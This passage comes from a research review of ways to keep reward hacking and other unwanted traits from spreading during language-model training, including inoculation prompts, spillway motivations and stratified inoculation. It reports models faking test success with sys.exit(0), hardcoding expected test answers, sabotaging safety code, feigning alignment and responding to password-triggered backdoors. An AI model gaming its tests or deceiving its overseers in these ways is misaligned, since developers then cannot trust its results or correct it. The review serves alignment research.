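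The unwanted trait in most of this work is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

### How a request can create more to absorb

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation from evolutionary biology describes how traits spread during RL. In its simplest form it is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z measures the trait in an answer, w is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability, and a bar marks an average over the model's answers. A trait spreads if answers that show it tend to gain probability, even if the reward doesn't target the trait. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking.

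If a fraction p of the answers show a trait, the covariance is p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀), where w₁ and w₀ are the average factors for answers with and without the trait. The covariance is zero if none or all of the answers show the trait, because then there is nothing to select between.

This is easy to see in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common RL method. GRPO compares each answer with others to the same task, so the model learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same score. The table assumes groups of eight answers and tasks on which only hacks earn reward.

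| Hacking rate at the start (per cent) | Groups with both hacks and honest answers (per cent) | Rise in log-odds needed to reach 99 per cent hacking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9.2 |
| 40 | 98 | 5.0 |
| 95 | 34 | 1.7 |

Suppose the model hacks 1 per cent of the time without a cue. A cue that raises this to 95 per cent leaves little to learn, as in supervised fine-tuning. A cue that raises it only to 40 per cent roughly halves what remains to be learned, but it also puts hacks in nearly every group, so the model starts learning from them at once. Without any cue, a short run might end before the model has learned to hack at all, so a partly effective cue can produce a model that hacks more than one trained without a cue.

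How much this matters depends on whether the model would have found the hacks anyway. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* suggests that it often would. Models trained in its four games with built-in loopholes often learned to exploit them without being told to.

### Permission to cheat

The best-known test of inoculation in RL is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They first taught a pretrained model about possible hacks, mainly by training it on synthetic documents that described them. One hack is to call `sys.exit(0)`, which ends a test program with a success code before any test can fail. They then trained the model with RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, chosen because the model could hack them.

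As the model learned to hack, other misbehaviour increased too. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be better aligned than it was. When it was given code to work on for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat but not when it acted as an agent, a pattern that resembles conditional misalignment.

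The researchers repeated the training with different system prompts. In one they discouraged hacking, in another they told the model that its only job was to pass the tests, and in a third they asked it to hack because this would help the developers find flaws in their training tasks. The model ended up hacking in every run, but the prompts that permitted hacking reduced the other misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the hacking rate exceeded 99 per cent. The prompt that discouraged hacking was also fixed, so conditionalization to a fixed wording probably can't explain the whole difference.

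The cue did not absorb the hacking itself. Anders and Alex point out in *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* that the models still hacked at test time and remained somewhat misaligned. They also cite a separate benchmark in which models trained with inoculation prompts kept hacking.

In one explanation of why permission to hack reduces sabotage, a model's behavior during training is evidence about which character it is playing. *Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs* considers three characters: a good AI, an evil one, and one that exploits flawed rewards but is otherwise good. The third is rare in pretraining data, so a model trained on its own hacks is more likely to adopt the evil character.

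Some invented numbers illustrate the size of this effect. Suppose that, without permission, the good character hacks in 0.1 per cent of tasks, the evil one in 50 per cent and the third in 90 per cent. With permission, the good character also hacks in 50 per cent of tasks. The table shows the probability of each character, calculated with Bayes' rule.

| Character | Before any hack (per cent) | After one hack | After one permitted hack |
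|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 98 | 9 | 98 |
| Evil | 1.9 | 83 | 2 |
| Good but hacks | 0.1 | 8 | 0.2 |

When hacking is permitted, it is not evidence about the model's character, so learning to hack need not change how the model sees itself. This is explaining away again, applied to the character behind the behaviour. It would also explain why the hacking persists, because the model learns that hacking is compatible with being good, and being good then gives it no reason to stop.

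The post's proposal, inoculation pretraining, is to make the third character more common in pretraining data. In the example, raising that character's starting probability from 0.1 to 2 per cent would cut the probability of the evil character after an unpermitted hack from 83 to 33 per cent. In a reply to the post, a member of a team working on a similar method reports modestly positive results but says the method isn't ready for production.

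### Use in production models

Anthropic announced MacDiarmid and colleagues' results in November 2025 and said it had been using inoculation prompting to train production Claude models. It recommended the method as a backstop for hacks that get past other defences. The experiments used real training tasks but a model trained for research, so the 75 to 90 per cent reduction wasn't measured on any released model.

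Anders and Alex think Claude Opus 4.6 was probably trained with inoculation prompting. They add that it still hacks on impossible tasks and sometimes on possible ones. If they are right about the training, this agrees with the laboratory result that hacking continues after the cue is removed.

Anthropic also tries to keep hacks and other misbehaviour out of training. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused its higher-risk RL tasks on unreleased models for several weeks and built a classifier to monitor them. It modified the classifier so that training wouldn't reward models for evading it. Most of the RL has resumed, but some tasks remain paused until someone reviews them by hand.

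### Writing under one prompt and training under another

An inoculation prompt in RL has two effects that work against each other. It gives the model a reason for the hacks, which is useful, but it also produces more of them. Recontextualization separates the two by using one prompt to write the answers and another to train on them. Azarbal and colleagues describe it in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming without Modifying the Specification* (2025). It has four steps:

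1. Add an instruction to the task that discourages the misbehaviour, such as a request not to write code just for the given tests.
2. Have the model write its answers under that prompt, and score them with the ordinary, flawed reward.
3. Replace the instruction with one that permits the misbehaviour, leaving the answers and scores unchanged.
4. Update the model as if it had written those answers under the permissive prompt.

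A small calculation shows why this can work even if the reward favours hacking. Suppose the model hacks in 20 per cent of its answers under a neutral prompt, 40 per cent under a permissive one and 5 per cent under a discouraging one. The trainer selects answers by their scores, which makes a hack three times as likely to be kept as an honest answer, and trains the model to match the kept answers. Selection then adds log 3, or about 1.1, to the log-odds of hacking, whichever prompt was used. The change in the model is therefore

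log 3 − [logit(p_train) − logit(p_write)]

where p_write and p_train are the hacking rates under the two prompts, and logit turns a probability into log-odds. The table assumes that the whole change carries over to the neutral prompt.

| Writing prompt | Training prompt | Change in log-odds | Hacking afterwards under the neutral prompt (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| neutral | neutral | +1.1 | 43 |
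| permissive | permissive | +1.1 | 43 |
| discouraging | neutral | −0.5 | 14 |
| discouraging | permissive | −1.4 | 6 |

Inoculation, in the second row, has no advantage in this first round. It helps later, when the rate of hacking under the permissive prompt approaches 100 per cent and there is little left to reinforce. Recontextualization helps immediately because the model trains on mostly honest answers in a context where it would have hacked more often. Recontextualization fails if the reward favours hacks so strongly that selection outweighs the difference between the two prompts, or if the model ignores the discouraging prompt.

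Azarbal and colleagues report that the method prevented models from learning to pursue an evaluation metric at the expense of answer quality, write code specially to pass incorrect tests, lie to users, or flatter them. The method worked without any improvement to the reward.

The method also has drawbacks. Training a model to behave well when the prompt permits misbehavior partly teaches it to disregard the prompt. Inoculation prompts on clean data can have the same effect. The updates also use answers that the model might rarely give under the training prompt. RL methods usually assume that the model wrote the answers under that prompt, so training can become less efficient or less stable. Finally, a prompt that discourages misbehavior could make the model less willing to try unusual but legitimate solutions, and RL can't reinforce solutions the model doesn't try.

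### A motivation in place of a prompt

Anders and Alex, writing for Redwood Research in 2026, propose giving the model a motivation before RL begins, namely a desire for a high score on its current task. They call this a spillway motivation, after the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam. When the model hacks during RL, training should then strengthen this desire and leave more dangerous motives alone.

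The developer can't delete a motivation after training the way they can delete a prompt, so they try to satisfy it instead. In deployment, they tell the model that it will get the maximum score whatever it does. Its desire for a score then gives it no reason to choose one action over another, so it acts on its other motives. This works only if the model believes the developer, is content with a score that takes no effort to provide, and still has good motives after RL.

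Anders and Alex offer the method as a second layer of defence because a model may stop paying attention to an inoculation prompt. If the prompt recommends hacking in every task, it is a constant cue, so the model gains nothing by checking it and hacking everywhere is easier. A motive that is active before RL might not depend on the model's attention to the prompt.

Some evidence suggests that dispositions taught to a model can survive later training. Anthropic trained models on synthetic documents that described AI systems as hacking or not hacking. This changed the models' reward hacking, and the changes often persisted through post-training. In other work, Anthropic used synthetic documents to improve a model's alignment, and the improvement lasted through RL. Neither result shows that a model can keep both a desire for scores and good motives while RL rewards only the desire for scores.

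### The first experiments

*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* tested the proposal on Llama 3.3 70B, using coding problems in which one test's expected answer was off by one. A correct program always failed that test and earned no reward, but the prompt listed all the tests, so the model could pass by writing the expected answers into its code.

The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents about PRISM-4, a fictional AI that cares about its score until it is satisfied. Then they fine-tuned it on 200 answers in which PRISM-4 is unsatisfied and decides to hack. During RL, they told the model in the prompt that it was unsatisfied, and at test time they told it that it was satisfied. For comparison, they trained other models with inoculation prompts alone.

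| Method | Hacking at test time (per cent, approximate) |
|---|---|
| Spillway motivation | 10 |
| Spillway motivation without the 200 answers | 100 |
| Best general inoculation prompt | 50 |
| Inoculation prompt that names the hack | 0 |

The comparison with the general prompt is uneven, as the researchers acknowledge, because the inoculated models had no training before RL. The 200 answers also demonstrated the same hack the model would meet in RL, so the spillway method, like the specific prompt, depended on knowing the hack in advance. A developer with that knowledge could often filter out or penalise the hacks instead. The test set had only ten problems, so the exact rates mean little.

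The results fit the idea that a cue works by leaving the model less to learn. After the 200 answers, the model already hacked about 40 per cent of the time when unsatisfied and almost never when satisfied. The prompt that named the hack also produced far more hacking at the start of RL than the general prompts did. Across the runs, models that learned less hacking during RL generally hacked less at test time. But the researchers picked out six of 95 runs that break this pattern. In some, the model learned a lot of hacking during RL but hacked little at test time, and in others it learned little but hacked a lot.

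The experiment also had no wanted trait for the model to learn. Every task was flawed, so training taught it nothing useful, and the researchers note that not training it at all would have been best. The model didn't quite adopt the intended persona either. An unsatisfied model should solve a simple problem honestly when the tests are correct, since that earns the same score, but this one still hacked. The 200 answers had taught it only that an unsatisfied PRISM-4 hacks, so it had apparently learned to link a word in the prompt to a behaviour (conditionalization) rather than acquiring a motive.

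### What could go wrong with a spillway

Some of the drawbacks that Anders and Alex list resemble those in earlier sections. A model that finds score-seeking acceptable may hack earlier and more often, as with a prompt that asks for hacks. It may also associate the skills it learns in RL with the desire for a score. Once that desire is satisfied, the model might stop using those skills or stop trying hard, and the wanted trait would disappear with the cue. If the motivation is combined with an inoculation prompt, the two would compete as explanations for the hacks, so each might absorb less.

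The model can also learn to hack by reflex, calling `sys.exit(0)` whenever it sees a test, without reasoning about its score. Satisfying a desire for a score would not stop this. In the terms used for leakage, the behaviour would have moved from the supplied cue into the model's defaults.

Other drawbacks are specific to motivations. A model with a unified goal may be better at planning than one with a collection of bad habits, which would make it more dangerous if it started to scheme. Explaining the purpose of a spillway also tells the model a good deal about its training, which it might use to resist being changed, although Anders and Alex say the same of inoculation prompts. They think the method is worth its risks mainly if other attempts at alignment fail, and that it may be undesirable for developers who are confident they can produce an aligned model without it.

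### Varied tasks favour general strategies

Frontier models train on many kinds of tasks, which could affect whether a trait stays tied to a cue. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward, over ones that work on only a few.

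An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows how this could happen. In each task, the model either reasons about how to get reward or uses a trick specific to that task. Learning on one task partly carries over to the others. If a fraction c carries over to each other task and the effects add up, the model learns a strategy 1 + (N − 1)c times as fast with N tasks as with one. If c is 0.1 for reward-seeking and 0.01 for the tricks, training on 100 tasks makes the model learn reward-seeking about 11 times as fast, but the tricks only about twice as fast. With enough different tasks, reward-seeking can therefore become more common than the tricks even if it starts out very rare.

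The result assumes that reward-seeking raises the model's score and transfers at least as well as the tricks do. The toy model also assumes that getting better at the tricks doesn't help a reward-seeker, but a reward-seeker still needs to know how to code to score well on a coding task.

Evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later versions of one OpenAI model sided more with what they believed their grader wanted. vigji (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026) ran the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect.

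If the prediction holds, trainers who rely on prompts face a problem. The inoculation prompt that worked best in the spillway experiments named the hack, but different tasks allow different hacks, so a trainer would need many such prompts. Each would be a local cue, reinforced only on its own tasks, while a general tendency to hack would be reinforced on all of them. Rotating through unrelated cues weakened absorption in the same way in the worked example of gradient starvation. One general prompt would avoid this, but in the spillway experiments it left the model hacking about half the time. A spillway motivation is meant to be both general and effective, because it supplies a harmless form of the strategy that varied training is expected to favour. However, the experiments so far have used only one kind of task and one kind of hack.

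## Making absorption more reliable

When every record pairs both traits with the same cue, the data don't show where either trait should appear. Researchers working on spurious correlations had a similar problem, and they got the best results by finding examples in which the shortcut and the label disagree and giving those examples extra weight.

### Giving weight to the exceptions

A common test is Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. A classifier can score well on average by relying on the background, so researchers report its accuracy on the combination of bird type and background where it does worst.

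Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, sort the training examples into groups by label and shortcut. They then choose the weights θ to minimise the loss of the worst group:

min_θ max_g L_g(θ)

where L_g is the average loss on group g. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair, this made no difference at first. Accuracy on the worst group was 41.1 per cent with or without it. The network had fitted almost every training picture, so no group had much loss left to reduce. When the researchers stopped training early, the method reached 88.3 per cent.

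Their method needs a group label for every training example. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (*Just Train Twice*, 2021) trained a first model briefly, collected the examples it got wrong, and repeated those many times when training a second model. Across four datasets, this closed 75 per cent of the gap between ordinary and group-robust training. They still needed a small set of examples with group labels to choose the settings.

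Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network normally on Waterbirds, then retrained only its last layer on a small set with balanced groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent. The network had evidently learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, add that networks sometimes discard useful features before the last layer, and they got better results by using features from every layer.

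If fine-tuned language models behave similarly, a few clean examples might be enough to bring out a wanted trait that has become tied to a cue, but an unwanted trait might be just as easy to bring back.

### What a clean example adds

A trainer who supplies a cue can choose which prompt goes with each answer. The table shows what each combination should teach.

| Prompt | Answer with both traits | Answer with the wanted trait only |
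|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompt | little, because the prompt absorbs the unwanted trait | not to show the unwanted trait even on request |
| Ordinary prompt | to show the unwanted trait by default | to show only the wanted trait by default |

Plain inoculation on the Spanish records uses only the first combination, so the data fit both "always use capitals" and "use capitals when the line about Spanish is present".

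The training data could also include records with answers in English capitals and no line about Spanish. If, under the second rule, the model uses capitals 1 per cent of the time when the line is absent, each new record leaves −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits, unexplained. If the first rule takes 200 more bits to learn (an invented figure), it requires fewer bits in total after about 30 such records. These records also count against a rule of always answering in Spanish.

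### Stratified inoculation

Dymkiewicz and colleagues use this idea in a method they call stratified inoculation prompting. They put a fixed inoculation prompt on the mixed examples, which show both traits, and varied ordinary prompts on the clean ones. In one set-up, the model should learn French but not capitals, and the inoculation prompt is "You write every response in ALL CAPS." The researchers divide the clean examples about equally among four kinds of prompt:

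- neutral prompts, such as "Please act as a supportive assistant"
- unrelated facts, such as where snow leopards live
- requests for the opposite, such as "Compose every reply using lowercase letters only"
- an instruction to reject the inoculation prompt, followed by its text.

The researchers assume that clean examples are scarce. In a training run of about 5,000 examples, only 250 distinct ones (5 per cent) are clean. The researchers repeat these to fill 25 per cent of the run, so each appears about five times, often with different prompts.

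The table compares this with plain inoculation, which used the same 250 clean examples once each and added the inoculation prompt to every training example. Scores run from 0 to 100. Leakage is the average score for the unwanted trait across six families of prompts that don't request it. The last column is for a model trained only on distinct clean examples.

| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait | Wanted trait, plain | Wanted trait, stratified | Leakage, plain | Leakage, stratified | Leakage, all clean |
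|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | Introducing itself | Sycophancy | 93.6 | 95.4 | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | French | Capitals | 52.9 | 71.2 | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stating its confidence | Poetic style | 67.9 | 81.0 | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Historical context | Dangerous sports advice | 76.7 | 83.0 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Technical terms | Harmful financial advice | 87.9 | 80.1 | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 |
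| Llama 3.1 70B | Advice for different circumstances | Dangerous medical advice | 82.9 | 90.2 | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 |

Leakage fell in every set-up, from an average of 52.9 to 22.4. The wanted trait became stronger in five of the six, although the gains for self-introduction and historical context could be noise. The drop for technical terms may come from the clean answers themselves, since the model trained only on them scored just 83.1.

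Emergent misalignment also fell, from 28.5 to 12.6 per cent after fine-tuning on financial advice, from 11.0 to 2.1 per cent after sports advice and from 29.3 to 10.6 per cent after medical advice. The financial figures are doubtful because only 36 per cent of the stratified model's answers were coherent enough to count, compared with 97 per cent of the original model's. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also repeated one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments on conditional misalignment, but both methods produced too few misaligned answers for a useful comparison.

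Several parts of the method helped reduce leakage. With each clean example used only once, average leakage was 53 when every example had the inoculation prompt, 43 when the clean ones had a single neutral prompt, and 35 when they had varied prompts. Repeating the clean examples lowered it to 22. For poetic style, however, a single neutral prompt raised leakage from 20 to 30.

Repetition alone doesn't explain the improvement. When the researchers repeated the clean examples just as often but left the inoculation prompt on them, leakage fell and the wanted trait became stronger, but stratified inoculation did better on both. The two versions differ only in the prompts on the clean examples.

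The most useful prompts seem to be those closest to the inoculation prompt. Leaving out the instruction to reject it raised leakage by 2.0 points, and leaving out requests for the opposite raised it by 1.5. Leaving out neutral prompts or unrelated facts had no clear effect. The closest prompts may help most because the unwanted trait leaks most under them, so clean examples there correct the largest errors.

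### How few clean examples are enough

Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tried only 50 distinct clean examples, or 1 per cent of the training run. Repeating them until they filled half the run lowered leakage by 25 points compared with using each once. On this scale, 0 is the original model and 100 is a model trained on mixed examples without protection. Repeating the clean examples to fill a quarter of the run worked about as well.

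With 250 clean examples, increasing their share of the run from a quarter to half made leakage slightly worse. At a quarter, repeating these examples led to slightly less leakage than using 1,250 distinct ones. Even 50 clean examples were useful here, although Puli and colleagues' results suggested that a model might memorise a small set. The varied prompts may have made memorising less effective.

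Clean examples must also show the wanted trait. In the set-up with French and capitals, the French score was 68.8 when the clean answers were in French, but 2.1, the same as the original model's, when they were in ordinary English. The model had learned from the English answers to use neither trait without the cue. The clean answers didn't have to come from the same source as the rest of the data, since French solutions to arithmetic problems gave a score of 63.5.

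A trainer with 250 clean examples could also discard the mixed ones. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained on the clean examples alone, repeating each about 20 times, leakage was no higher than with stratified inoculation in any of the six set-ups, and the wanted trait was about as strong in four. The mixed examples clearly helped only with historical context, where they raised the wanted trait's score from 66.2 to 83.0, and with technical terms, where they raised it from 73.0 to 80.1. With technical terms, training on the clean examples alone also made nearly half the answers too garbled to score.

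This comparison weakens the case for stratified inoculation on simple traits. Most of the wanted traits here are matters of style, which a model can learn from a few hundred examples. The method should be more useful for a skill that takes thousands of examples to learn, but these experiments didn't test one.

### Which labelling mistakes matter

Someone has to decide which examples are clean, and some decisions will be wrong. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested both kinds of mistake by swapping answers while leaving the prompts in place.

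| Mistake | Share affected (per cent) | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 22.4 |
| mixed examples treated as clean | 5 | 29.7 |
| mixed examples treated as clean | 25 | 43.8 |
| mixed examples treated as clean | 50 | 58.9 |
| clean examples treated as mixed | 5 | 21.7 |
| clean examples treated as mixed | 50 | 20.1 |

Each percentage is a share of only the group containing the mistakes, so wrongly treating 5 per cent of the supposedly clean examples changed 60 of about 5,000 places in the training run. That still raised leakage by 7.3 points. Putting the inoculation prompt on nearly 1,900 clean answers lowered leakage slightly.

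The earlier calculation for the Spanish records suggests why. At the first training step, a record without the added line pushes the model to speak Spanish by default about 20 times as hard as a record with it. The stratified method also repeats each mistake about five times. By contrast, a clean answer with an unnecessary inoculation prompt can't teach the unwanted trait, because the answer doesn't contain that trait.

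A trainer should therefore treat an example as clean only when confident that it is, and put the inoculation prompt on every doubtful one. If half the supposedly clean examples are really mixed, leakage is higher than with plain inoculation. The mistakes in this experiment were random, whereas a real classifier would probably miss the same subtle forms of the trait repeatedly.

### Limiting access to the unwanted trait

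After stratified inoculation, a model still shows the unwanted trait when given the inoculation prompt. Dymkiewicz and colleagues propose two extensions for cases where users shouldn't be able to bring the trait out even on purpose.

The first, backdoor dilution, adds the inoculation prompt to some clean answers. As the share of clean answers under that prompt rose from zero to half, the unwanted trait under the same prompt fell roughly in proportion. The wanted trait stayed strong, and average leakage under other prompts didn't rise.

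But about half of the trait's strength remained, so dilution weakens the trigger but doesn't remove it. Dilution also needs many more clean answers. The experiment replaced up to 1,875 mixed answers with clean versions. In an earlier report on the project, Dymkiewicz and colleagues put rephrased inoculation prompts on some clean examples. The model then showed the trait much less when given new requests for it, but the exact inoculation prompt still brought out the trait as strongly as before.

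Their second extension, password-locked inoculation, adds a condition to the inoculation prompt on mixed examples, so that its request applies only when the password "dziew" is present. This rare string is a single token in each model's vocabulary. Some clean examples get the inoculation prompt with a wrong password or none, and the rest get ordinary prompts, usually with a wrong password added. The model should learn to show the unwanted trait only when the right password is present, and a provider could remove that password from users' messages.

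Scores for the unwanted trait were 36 to 81 points higher with the inoculation prompt and the right password than with the highest-scoring alternative, in which the password was wrong, altered or missing. After training on medical advice, the model gave misaligned answers 71.0 per cent of the time with the right password and at most 14.6 per cent of the time with the alternatives.

The lock has weaknesses:

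- **The password works without the inoculation prompt.** With a request to be a helpful assistant, it raised the score for dangerous medical advice from 25.0 to 55.3.
- **Near copies may work too.** Putting the password in square brackets gave a sycophancy score of 39.6, compared with 22.5 for no password, although this result varied widely between training runs.
- **A leaked password is a stronger trigger than the ordinary inoculation prompt.** After sports advice, it produced misaligned answers 49.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25.9 per cent for a matching model trained without passwords.

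A reserved token that providers can block from user input also worked, but only in a pilot with one set-up and one training run. As with Lee and colleagues' token, none of this protects a model whose weights are public.

### Inoculating only the affected examples

If only some of the data show the unwanted trait, a trainer can inoculate those examples and leave the default prompt on the rest. This is simpler than stratified inoculation because it doesn't involve varied prompts or repetition.

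Small experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tested this with data in which every answer had a wanted trait and half also had an unwanted one. The wanted trait was either writing in capitals or citing sources, and the unwanted one was malice, hallucination or sycophancy. Inoculating only the affected half preserved more of the capitals than inoculating everything and suppressed the unwanted trait about as well. For citations, the choice made little difference. Hallucination remained high after training on the data with citations, possibly because the language model that added the citations had invented some of them.

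Part of the apparent benefit comes from conditionalization. The clean training examples used the same default prompt as the tests, while the affected examples used a different one. As a result, adding an irrelevant sentence about bananas to the affected examples' prompt also seemed to suppress malice. That effect weakened under a different neutral test prompt, whereas the effect of the real inoculation prompt largely held up. Each result comes from one training run and 20 questions per trait, so small differences mean little.

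The same experiments tried two ways to find an unwanted trait that nobody had identified in advance. In the simpler one, a language model read the data, flagged suspicious examples and wrote an inoculation prompt for them. The other used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. It had four steps:

1. Run the original model's own answers and the training answers through the model, and find the 200 features whose activity rises most in the training answers.
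2. Have a language model describe each feature, and set aside those that the wanted trait or ordinary assistant behaviour explains.
3. Write an inoculation prompt from the remaining descriptions.
4. Put that prompt on any example where at least three of its ten most changed features are suspicious.

The autoencoder's prompts suppressed the trait in the data about as well as a prompt written by someone who already knew what the trait was. They were less reliable against side effects, such as the increase in hallucination and sycophancy after training on malicious answers. Those traits weren't in the training answers, so an inspection of the answers could easily miss them. Testing the fine-tuned model for unexpected traits is therefore still necessary.

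### A procedure for trainers

These results suggest an order of work for supervised fine-tuning. Dymkiewicz and colleagues didn't test whether the separation survives later reinforcement learning.

1. **Measure elicitation.** Try several inoculation prompts on the original model and record both the unwanted and the wanted trait. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues found that stronger elicitation usually meant better protection, although with Mixtral, a prompt containing an example of a hack brought out no hacking beforehand and still protected well. If the first prompt is weak, try other wordings. Riché and colleagues found that their original prompts often failed to bring out harmful advice or misalignment, so they wrote ten variants and kept the best, which asked the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor".

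2. **Choose the form of the cue.** Use a prompt if the model follows it, and consider a frozen adapter if it refuses or can't do what the prompt asks. The experiments with hate speech and a cipher support this directly. Keep the wording of the inoculation prompt fixed, since Grant and colleagues found that varying it weakened protection. Combining an adapter with stratified clean examples is reasonable, but the case for it rests on analogy, because the stratified experiments used only prompts.

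3. **Find or write clean examples.** In the stratified experiments, 250 were enough and even 50 helped, provided they showed the wanted trait. For the Spanish records, a trainer could translate a few hundred answers into English and keep the capitals. *Just Train Twice* suggests a way to find candidates in a larger dataset. A clean answer should surprise the original model more than a mixed one when the inoculation prompt is present, so a trainer could inspect the examples whose loss the prompt lowers least. This way of searching rests only on analogy.

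4. **Vary the prompts on clean examples.** Include requests for the opposite and explicit rejections of the inoculation prompt, since leaving these out increased leakage. Repeating the clean examples until they fill about a quarter of the training run is a sensible starting point. Before relying on the mixed data, also train a model on the clean examples alone, which did as well or better in four of the six set-ups.

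5. **Limit training length.** Grant and colleagues found that more passes through the data weakened the protection from a set of three prompts, but they also strengthened the wanted trait, so stopping as early as possible isn't always best. Save several versions during training and compare both traits in each. It is probably better to choose by the worst family of prompts than by the average. This advice rests on analogy with image classifiers, where Liu and colleagues got 86.7 per cent on the worst group in Waterbirds when they chose settings by that group, and 62.5 per cent when they chose by average accuracy. The early stopping in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments is also only an analogy, since it kept a network from memorising rare groups, not from overriding a cue.

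6. **Test across families of prompts.** Keep some families out of training and include prompts that copy the inoculation prompt's sentence structure, which caused the most leakage in all three of Dymkiewicz and colleagues' harmful-advice set-ups. Tan and colleagues, in the other *Inoculation Prompting*, brought misalignment back with a prompt about writing secure code, so harmless-sounding prompts belong in the test too. The correlations in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* support using the model's activations to choose further prompts, at least for Qwen2.5. Test general abilities as well. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, stratified inoculation raised average accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 46.9 to 53.5 per cent, but in the sycophancy set-up it lowered accuracy on a test of following instructions by 8.4 points.
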